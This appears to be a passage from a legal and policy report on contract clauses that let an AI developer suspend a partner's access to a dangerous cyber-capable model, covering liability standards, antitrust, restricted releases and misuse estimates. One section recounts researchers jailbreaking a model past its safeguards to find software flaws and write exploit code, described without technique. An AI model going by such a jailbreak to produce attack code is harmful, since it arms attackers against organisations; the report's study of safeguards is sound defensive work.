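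| Wording | What the court examines | Who has to prove it | Likely result in the invented dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sole discretion" | Whether D was dishonest or arbitrary; in California, perhaps nothing | P | D probably wins, unless the email explains the decision |
| "Good faith" | Whether the head of safety believed the finding | P | Depends on the email and on the head of safety's testimony |
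| "Reasonably determines" | Whether D's evidence and process supported the finding | D for its grounds, unless the contract reverses this | D probably wins at first, but not if it ignores P's retest |
| Objective test | Whether the model meets the trigger | D | D loses, because the evidence is evenly balanced |

An objective test would suit the customer, but it would also discourage the developer from suspending a model on early evidence, when a suspension can do the most good. "Sole discretion" would make suspension too easy. A reasonableness standard seems the best of the four standards for a short suspension, since it protects a developer that acts honestly and carefully but turns out to be wrong. The contract should state who has to prove what, because courts may otherwise disagree.

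### Restoring access or paying damages

P would first want the model back. An American federal court deciding whether to order this before trial considers whether P is likely to win, whether P would suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side would be hurt more, and where the public interest lies. P's lost sales can be measured in money, which counts against an order, though the permanent loss of its customers might be harder to measure. The public interest is a bigger obstacle, because few judges would want, after only a few days' argument, to order the release of a model that its own maker calls dangerous.

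After a full trial, P could ask for specific performance, an order that makes D carry out the contract. In Delaware, P would need to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, as Akorn had to, a higher standard than preponderance. Even the unusually fast Akorn case took more than five months from termination to judgment. D's 30-day suspension would end long before a judgment, so P's realistic remedy is damages.

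Damages may be too small to deter D. Suppose P buys access from D for $4 billion a year and resells it for $5 billion. Thirty days without the models would cost P about $82 million in profit and D about $330 million in fees. If P gave in on price, D would gain $3.5 billion, or $1 billion a year for the remaining three and a half years. D would therefore expect to profit if the chance of P giving in was above about 12%, even if it knew it would have to pay the damages in full. A contractual cap on damages would make the tactic even cheaper.

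The law of duress offers P some protection. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier of radar parts stopped deliveries until its customer, which had a deadline with the US Navy, agreed to higher prices. New York's highest court let the customer recover the increase. P could make the same claim after a wrongful suspension, but it would have to show that it couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere in time and that D had no right to suspend. Whether D had that right would depend on the wording of the clause.

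D and P would probably prefer arbitration to a public court. They could choose an arbitrator who understands security testing, and neither would want working attack instructions among the exhibits. Many arbitration rules also provide for an emergency arbitrator who can act within days. But an American court can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers, so a bad decision would usually stand. Arbitration would also keep the dispute from outsiders, so if a developer loses over a false safety claim, its next partner may never hear of it. The exact wording of the 2019 Microsoft–OpenAI clause became public only because it was an exhibit in a lawsuit.

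### Refusing to supply a rival

Many cloud companies build their own models. If P is one of them, a suspension harms a competitor as well as a customer, and P may have a claim under competition law even if D kept to the contract.

This claim would be difficult to win in the United States. A company acting alone can usually refuse to sell to any customer. Section 2 of the Sherman Act limits that freedom only for a company that has, or is close to having, monopoly power. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell its rival tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales to hurt its rival and had no good business reason for doing so. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of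 liability.

D has several strong competitors, so P might struggle to prove monopoly power. The price dispute also doesn't resemble *Aspen*, since D wants P to pay more, not to leave the market. P would have a better case if D had a monopoly, refused to sell to P at any price, and kept selling the model directly to P's customers. A genuine danger would be a good defence, but a judge would have to decide whether it was genuine. California has enacted its own ban on monopolisation, which will give enforcers there a separate basis for action from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

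The European Union is stricter with dominant companies, and dominance is a lower bar than monopoly. The European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), which announced new guidelines on exclusionary practices in September, lists refusal to supply as an example of abuse. According to Mondaq's summary of the guidelines, *European Commission*, a market share of 50% or more held over time may be enough to show dominance, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%.

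The *Bronner* ruling of 1998 gave dominant companies a strong defence for refusing access, because a rival had to show that access was indispensable and that the refusal was likely to eliminate competition from that rival. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence in *Android Auto*, a case about Google's refusal to let another company's app work with its software for cars. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that the *Bronner* conditions do not apply to a digital platform that its owner built partly for others to use. A hosted model that D sells to outside businesses looks like such a platform. If D were dominant, it would have to justify a refusal. Quinn Emanuel reads the ruling as requiring clear reasons and accepting only narrow justifications linked to the platform's integrity and security. A documented finding that a model can break into well-defended systems might qualify,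 although the court was thinking of threats to the platform itself and D is worried about harm to outsiders.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Developers have cut off customers for openly commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive complained that he had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf that July and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again.

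OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, a rival coding tool, in August 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. It gave the change of owner as its reason in a post titled *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

Both companies were open about their commercial motives, so neither case involved a false safety claim, but both cases make developers' safety claims harder to believe. A partner now knows that a developer may withdraw a model because of who owns the customer, and that the partner's own plans could prompt the withdrawal. If D had once cut off a customer in this way, P's lawyers would try to use that as evidence of D's motive.

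A court couldn't infer much from the length of a notice period alone. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks, which is considerate in a commercial dispute but would be hard to reconcile with a claim of urgent danger. Anthropic gave a few days, which would fit such a claim better, but its reasons had nothing to do with danger. A court would learn more from whether the developer withdrew the same model from everyone whose access posed the same risk.

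D can ask for a separate right to end the contract if a competitor buys P. D would then be less tempted to misuse the safety clause by presenting a commercial decision as a safety finding. P might accept this if the notice period is long enough for it to move its customers to another model.

### Agreements among developers

If D suspends a dangerous model alone, P and its customers may buy a rival's. D might therefore want other developers to withhold similar models at the same time. Agreeing with them to do so is much riskier under competition law than acting alone, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade even if none of the companies has a monopoly.

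In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind, called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and resume when they have met agreed safety thresholds. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) assessed the legal risk of the different versions of the scheme.

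The antitrust risk is low if each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, because there is no agreement to prosecute. The risk is highest if developers sign a contract with each other to pause. A court might treat that as an agreement to limit output, which American courts usually condemn "per se", without considering any justification. Alaga and Schuett also proposed that each developer could contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the risk, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring by doing so.

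The terms that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement. Even if a court weighed benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders. But a developer that lost such a case would have to pay three times the damages, so few company lawyers would advise taking the risk.

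*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) compares a pause in AI development to a case from the car industry. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers that had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been, whereas a pause would be meant to make AI safer. Even so, the case shows that an agreement about technical development can be a cartel even if it doesn't mention price.

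American chatbot subscribers have already sued developers over public statements less formal than a contract. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators and called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, customers of the four companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, arguing that this was an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that social media posts formed a binding agreement. SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026), and in November a judge refused to separate it from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever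 Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety talks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Other current and former officials argued that existing law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls a 2014 government statement on sharing cyber-threat information a useful model, but adds that it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. D could therefore probably warn its rivals about a flaw its model has found, but agreeing with them to withhold their models would be legally riskier.

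The clause in D and P's agreement avoids this problem if D decides alone and only evidence about D's own model can trigger the clause. The Evaluator could complicate this if it also works for other developers, as METR already does for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If several developers gave one evaluator the power to suspend their models on the same test, the arrangement would start to resemble Alaga and Schuett's common auditor. Separate contracts and separate decisions would lower the risk, provided that a suspension at one developer doesn't automatically cause one at another.

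### The standard in the invented agreement

D and P could add these paragraphs to their invented agreement.

> (10) D's head of safety may declare a Provisional Trigger only if he or she honestly believes that the conditions in paragraph 2 exist, and a reasonable specialist with the same evidence could agree. (11) Before D suspends P, the head of safety must record the evidence, the reasons and any milder measures considered. Nobody responsible for D's prices or sales may take part. D must also suspend every other customer whose access poses the same risk. If P sends new test results, the head of safety must answer them in writing within five days. (12) In a dispute, D must prove that it complied with paragraphs 10 and 11. The Evaluator's decision binds both companies unless one of them proves fraud, a conflict of interest or a failure to apply paragraph 1. (13) D and P may not agree to a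 higher price during a suspension or for 90 days afterwards. No cap on damages protects D if it suspended P for a commercial purpose. (14) Three arbitrators, one of them a security specialist, decide disputes under New York law. They may order new tests at any time, but may end a suspension only if D has breached paragraph 10 or 11 or the Evaluator's decision is not binding. They must publish their decision without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. (15) If a competitor of D buys P, D may end the agreement on 180 days' notice. D may not use a suspension for this purpose.

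Paragraph 10 requires the developer's judgement to be both honest and reasonable. It uses "could" rather than "would" for a specialist's agreement because competent people will read early evidence differently. In the invented dispute, 6 successes in 10 attempts would probably satisfy paragraph 10 for a 30-day suspension, even though D would lose under an objective test.

The record required by paragraph 11 gives the arbitrators the material that English judges look for after *Braganza*. The duty to answer new results comes from the student's case in New York. The email from the head of sales would not breach the paragraph if the head of safety ignored it, but D would have to prove that the head of safety did so.

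Paragraph 12 makes D prove its case because D holds nearly all the evidence. It treats the Evaluator differently because American courts usually accept the honest decision of an independent third party named in a contract, such as an architect who certifies a building. An Evaluator with no stake in the price deserves similar trust.

Paragraph 13's ban on price increases removes most of the $3.5 billion that D could gain from a false suspension. D could still threaten a future suspension in negotiations, and no wording can entirely prevent that. D might also wait out the 90 days, so P's lawyers may ask for a longer period.

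## Setting what the partner loses and making sure it can be taken away

Developer D and partner P still have to agree what P loses when the Decision-Maker finds one of D's models dangerous. In this hypothetical agreement, D could suspend the flaw-finding model, or leave it running and block only the requests that concern D. The table lists the possible consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | When it fits | What it costs the partner |
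|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | A filter can recognise the dangerous requests | The filter also blocks some harmless requests |
| Removal of dangerous functions | Few ordinary customers need those functions | Sales to security firms and others who do need them |
| Access for vetted users only | The model is very useful to defenders but dangerous in general hands | Most of its customers for that model, and the expense of vetting the rest |
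| No new models | The danger lies in a model the partner does not have yet | Little at first, but more as rivals' models improve |
| Suspension | Nobody knows yet how serious the danger is, or a fix is on its way | All use of the model for a time |
| Termination | The partner has broken the restrictions or cannot apply them | The rest of the contract |
| Return or destruction of weights | The partner holds a copy that it may no longer use | The ability to run the model, if it complies |

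Withholding new models can quickly become expensive for the partner. On Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 32.4% on a coding test called FrontierCode, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scores 49.1%. A partner that could only sell Fable 5.1 would soon have trouble keeping its customers. But withholding new models would still leave P with the flaw-finding model it already has from D.

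### The restricted releases of 2026

Developers mostly used the middle of this range in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. About 150 more were to join in June. By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some of those flaws would have been found anyway, but with so many found, withholding the model from everyone would probably have harmed defenders.

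Anthropic then began to release one model in two versions. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again with version 5.2.

The safeguards described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. If they block a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them is likely to reach only harmless material. As a result, legitimate users also have more requests blocked.

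A partner can lose little outside the risky subjects. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic published only Mythos 5.2's scores on its two cybersecurity tests, so a partner could not tell how much useful security work Fable 5.2 can still do.

OpenAI also withheld GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions from the general release. Vetted customers can apply to use OpenAI's most capable models for security work through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5 in June. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access, the highest of which was a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

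If D split its model in this way, P could go on selling the general version. But both versions would run on the same weights, so anyone who fully defeated the safeguards on the general version would get the abilities of the restricted one.

### Terms of admission

The most detailed admission terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on approved users |
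|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It moved the existing Glasswing members into that tier.

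Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give a business registration number. Red Team applicants must show that they do this work professionally, for instance with an accreditation or public credit for a flaw they reported. Anthropic normally retains members' data to monitor for misuse. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things.

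Some restrictions take effect automatically. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members of OpenAI's programme would return to standard access from 1 September if they did not log in with a physical security key. Such rules suit mild consequences because both sides can easily check whether they have been followed.

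For anything less clear-cut, both companies kept wide discretion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies". OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as it stood in August, went further by letting OpenAI do whatever it thought necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending a customer's access "without refund". The words "or its business" seem to allow a purely commercial decision. The customer also had to cover, without limit, outsiders' claims arising from any use of its credentials that broke the addendum.

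A security firm may accept such terms because it can go back to the ordinary model, but P could not build a $4 billion-a-year business on them. OpenAI also warned in June that a purchase or commercial agreement did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June, the company received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

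The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the order gave no details of the government's concern.

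Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the suspension at 18 days.

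Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The dispute therefore ended with the mildest of the possible consequences. The suspension prevented anyone from using the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the fix, but this did little good if other models could do the same things.

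Customers' contracts gave them very little protection. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving that customer. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is gone, but it owes the customer nothing for this or any other suspension. ConductAtlas recorded the same wording on suspension and liability in May, so that wording very probably applied in June.

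A customer with only American staff and users might have argued that the order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could have replied that it had no quick way to verify that they were all American. Even if the customer had won, a separate term would have excluded lost profits and limited damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

Customers who paid by usage were not charged for a model they could not use. Subscribers had paid in advance, and Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* treats payments as non-refundable unless its terms or the law provide otherwise. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. All customers kept access to Anthropic's other models.

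After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. D and P could use a similar scale to match the consequence to the danger. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two measures, which would justify a new filter but not a suspension.

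### Control over the servers

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, but it could not switch it off for foreigners alone. A developer that cannot tell users apart can only leave a model on for everyone or turn it off for everyone, even if the contract sets out steps in between. The developer's options also depend on where the model runs.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a request, an account or the whole model without anyone's help, but it cannot take back what the model has already produced. If one of P's customers had used D's model to find a hundred flaws, the list would still be useful to an attacker after D suspended access.

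On a partner's cloud, the developer depends on systems the partner built. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. In the autumn, Amazon's main service for AI models, Bedrock, did not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic limited its security programme there to organisations exempt from data retention. On Google's equivalent service, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic themselves.

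A cloud company that resells a model also loses revenue when it switches the model off, so the developer should have its own way to shut the model off. For instance, the developer could encrypt the weights and issue a decryption key that expires every day. The model would then stop when the developer withheld the next key. This is weaker than having the developer run the model itself, because an operator determined to keep the model might copy the weights while they are decrypted.

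Destroying the weights is the most severe consequence in the table and the hardest to enforce. A developer that has delivered the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can only demand that the partner delete them, sign a certificate of deletion and allow an inspection. An inspector can find a copy that the partner kept by mistake, but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

D is in the strongest position if the invented agreement requires the model to run on D's own servers. But P's customers reach the model through P, so D might not be able to tell their requests apart. If one customer were planning an attack, D might have to cut them all off. P could avoid this by attaching a code to each request that identifies the customer without revealing its name.

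### P's customers and P's next owner

D has no contract with P's customers, so it cannot sue them for breaking its rules. But it can require P to include those rules in P's customer contracts, through what lawyers call a flow-down term. Anthropic's terms work partly this way. They require a customer's users to follow Anthropic's policies and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

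P needs such terms for its own protection too. Suppose P has promised a hospital group 30 days' notice before any interruption, and D suspends the model overnight. P's contract with D requires it to stop the service immediately, which breaks its promise to the hospitals, so it will owe them damages. P's customer contracts therefore have to let P apply every restriction that D can impose, as quickly as D can impose it.

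For the most dangerous functions, developers have restricted resale itself, in addition to using flow-down terms. OpenAI's June terms prohibited any use of its trusted access on behalf of outside customers. Anthropic now allows two kinds of use for customers. In a managed service, the partner's staff use the model and give the customer only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model freely, which is what P sells. If D adopted the same rules, P could still have its own staff run security checks for customers.

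A sale of P could also leave D supplying a dangerous model to an owner it had never vetted. Many contracts, including Anthropic's standard terms, forbid a customer to transfer the contract without consent. But courts usually do not treat a purchase of P's shares as a transfer, because P is still the same legal party.

The admission programmes partly address this. Anthropic's approval covers only the organisation that applied, so a buyer could not use P's approval for its other businesses. OpenAI's August addendum required customers to report material changes to the information in their applications. Neither rule clearly requires the developer to vet a new owner. In D and P's agreement, paragraph 15 covers a purchase by a competitor, but its 180 days' notice is far too long if the buyer has poor security or works for a hostile government.

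### Notice, reasons and a way back

P's lawyers will want advance notice of any restriction. D should refuse when the danger is urgent, because notice would give a malicious customer time to use the model before losing access. P can reasonably ask D to tell it the moment access stops and to give reasons soon afterwards. The reasons can omit attack details, but they should let P tell its customers which uses are affected and for roughly how long.

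Access to older models matters more to P than an apology or a small credit. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, and P's customers could manage with a similar substitute for many tasks. D would have to reserve enough computing capacity for the older model, which costs money even when nobody is using it.

P also needs a way to get the model back. Organisations that Anthropic turns down for its security programme can apply again after seven days and keep any lower tier of access they already have. P's contract should go further and state what evidence would end a restriction, who will examine it and by when. Without a deadline, D could let a temporary suspension continue indefinitely.

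### The consequences in the invented agreement

D and P could complete their invented clause with these paragraphs.

> (16) D may suspend the Model for up to 24 hours without notice if its head of safety honestly believes that Severe Harm could occur before he or she completes the record in paragraph 11. D must then restore access or declare a Provisional Trigger. D may not repeat the suspension on the same evidence. (17) During a Provisional Trigger or after a Trigger, D must use the mildest effective measure: added safeguards, blocked functions, access for vetted users only, or suspension of the Model. The Evaluator may order a different measure. (18) D must tell P at once which measure applies, give reasons within 24 hours, and keep supplying its other models, including the last version before the Model, unless a determination covers them. (19) P pays no fees for use that a measure prevents.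 If the Evaluator finds that a Trigger has occurred, P must buy the same amount of access at the same price after the fifth year. (20) Either company may ask the Evaluator to lift or relax a measure. The Evaluator must answer within 14 days. If a suspension lasts 180 days, P may end the agreement and will then owe nothing further. (21) P's customer contracts must allow P to apply any measure within an hour and must ban further resale. P must attach a customer code to every request. D may end the agreement if P refuses to apply a measure. (22) If P has a new owner, D may limit P to models with full safeguards for up to 30 days while it vets that owner. D may extend the limit only if the Evaluator finds a security risk.

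D must normally write its record before suspending P, but paragraph 16 lets the head of safety write it up to a day after the model is switched off. The outside review then takes up to 30 days under paragraph 7, so a suspension that the Evaluator does not support lasts at most 31 days, unless D obstructs a review that the Evaluator started.

P's daily fee is $10.96 million, and the relief in paragraph 19 depends on how much of the service P loses:

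> relief per day = daily fee × the Model's share of P's use × the share of that use that the measure prevents.

Suppose the flaw-finding model accounts for 60% of P's use, and a quarter of that use involves the functions D wants to block.

| What P loses | Fee relief for 24 hours | Fee relief for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of D's models | $11 million | $329 million |
| The flaw-finding model | $6.6 million | $197 million |
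| Only its cyber functions | $1.6 million | $49 million |

Blocking the cyber functions costs D a quarter as much as suspending the model, so D can justify it on weaker evidence. The companies may still argue about the last part of the formula. For example, if customers leave because a new filter keeps blocking harmless requests, P will count their lost use, while D will blame P's prices.

Full fee relief makes a false alarm expensive for D, but it would also discourage a justified suspension. The second sentence of paragraph 19 is meant to reduce that problem. Suppose D suspends all its models for three months, halfway through the second year, and the Evaluator finds that a Trigger has occurred. D misses $986 million in fees but receives the same amount about three and a half years later. The delay costs D about $155 million at an interest rate of 5% a year, and about $233 million at 8%.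 In the earlier illustration, D expected to lose $200 million of its own money by leaving the model on sale, so it would gain from suspending at 5% but not at 8%.

P would bear some of the cost in either case, because fee relief does not replace its resale profit (about $2.7 million a day in the earlier example). P may also regret having to buy access at today's price after the fifth year if models have become much cheaper by then. Its lawyers might accept the extra purchase only at the market price, which would give D less reason to suspend a dangerous model.

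## Estimating how much misuse the clause prevents

Suspending the flaw-finding model in the hypothetical agreement would cost developer D and cloud company P money from the first day. The benefit is harder to measure, because it depends on what a few malicious users would have done with the model and what they can use instead.

### A four-step estimate

The developer can estimate how much misuse the clause prevents by asking who loses access, what harm they or their customers could have done with the model, what substitute they can get, and how soon.

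Most people who lose access under the clause are harmless, so the developer needs to estimate how many are misusers, meaning customers who plan an attack and criminals who use a customer's stolen login. The clause doesn't affect a government with its own model or a criminal who already gets by with a free one. The developer can't identify every misuser in advance, but it can get a rough starting figure from the number of accounts it has closed for misuse.

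D should count only the harm that the model adds to what these people can already do. Anthropic analysed its records of malicious users and found that they mostly used AI to prepare attacks, but also used it in the later, more complex stages. It concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones worked less well, because AI can link many parts of an attack. D therefore can't assume that an unskilled customer is harmless. However, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought much of the AI-written attack code in circulation was not very good, because few criminals had the skill to use the models well.

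A misuser who is denied access could switch to a rival's hosted model, possibly the same day, though the rival can also watch for misuse. Criminals also sell each other stolen access keys and models adapted for crime. The most important substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A misuser may prefer one even if it is less capable, since nobody can monitor its use or cut off access.

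D can combine the answers in a formula. Let *h* be the extra harm per month that the excluded users would do with the model, *W* the number of months D withholds it, and *S* the number of months before a substitute appears (no more than *W*). Let *q* be the share of the extra harm that the substitute makes possible. Then

> harm prevented = *h* × [*S* + (1 − *q*) × (*W* − *S*)].

If the substitute is as useful as the model, *q* is 1 and the benefit stops growing when the substitute appears. If the substitute is useless, *q* is 0 and every month counts toward the benefit.

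### How soon a substitute arrives

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous because the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

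Epoch says even this may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason matters for access clauses because a withheld model may have no public scores and would then be missing from the comparison.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives more specific figures for cyberattacks. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that simulation than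 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag there was probably more than seven months.

AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It also warned against applying the figures to other capabilities, so they would not help if D's clause covered biological weapons.

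CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February, and about as capable overall as one from the previous December. According to CAISI, a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but scored only 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

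Z.ai announced the next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the model 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on an index of cyber skills.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
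|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter criterion |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months on cyber, 6 overall |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed models on general sale. Withholding a model might lengthen the lag, because other developers can't train their own models on its answers. Claude Mythos Preview allows a direct test because Anthropic never put it on general sale. Anthropic compared it with GLM-5.3 on the flaws in ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built a complete attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. That difference is small enough to be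 chance. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview in April, so on this test the restriction delayed wider access to a comparable model by less than five months.

One test is not much evidence. Epoch's broader index puts GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached by early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Five months is a reasonable assumption for a cyber example, but D should also calculate the result for three and nine months.

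### Twelve months withheld, five months gained

In the earlier illustration, the expected harm from leaving D's model on sale was $4 billion over three months, or about $1.33 billion a month. Suppose that D withholds the model for 12 months and that all of the expected harm comes from people who lose access.

| Substitute | Expected harm prevented in 12 months |
|---|---|
| None appears | $16 billion |
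| After 5 months, 70% as useful | $9.5 billion |
| After 5 months, equally useful | $6.7 billion |
| Equally useful and available from the start | Nothing |

If an equally useful substitute is available after five months, the last seven months of the suspension prevent no misuse. They still cost D about $1.4 billion in delayed or lost fees, assuming as before that the model accounts for 60% of P's use.

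Even $6.7 billion may be too high, because the formula assumes that an attacker who can't strike in March does no extra damage later. That is roughly true of a gang that works steadily and loses five months of income. But an attacker who wants to break into one particular power company can wait for the substitute and do it in August. The delay then prevents nothing unless the company has become harder to attack in the meantime.

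In those five months, defenders would have to find the flaws that attackers are likely to find, preferably by using the same model. The software's makers would have to write and test repairs, and thousands of organisations would have to install them. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws, the makers repair 75% of those, and users install 60% of the repairs before the substitute appears. Together they would have closed 36% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6). If users installed 90% of the repairs, they would have closed 54%.

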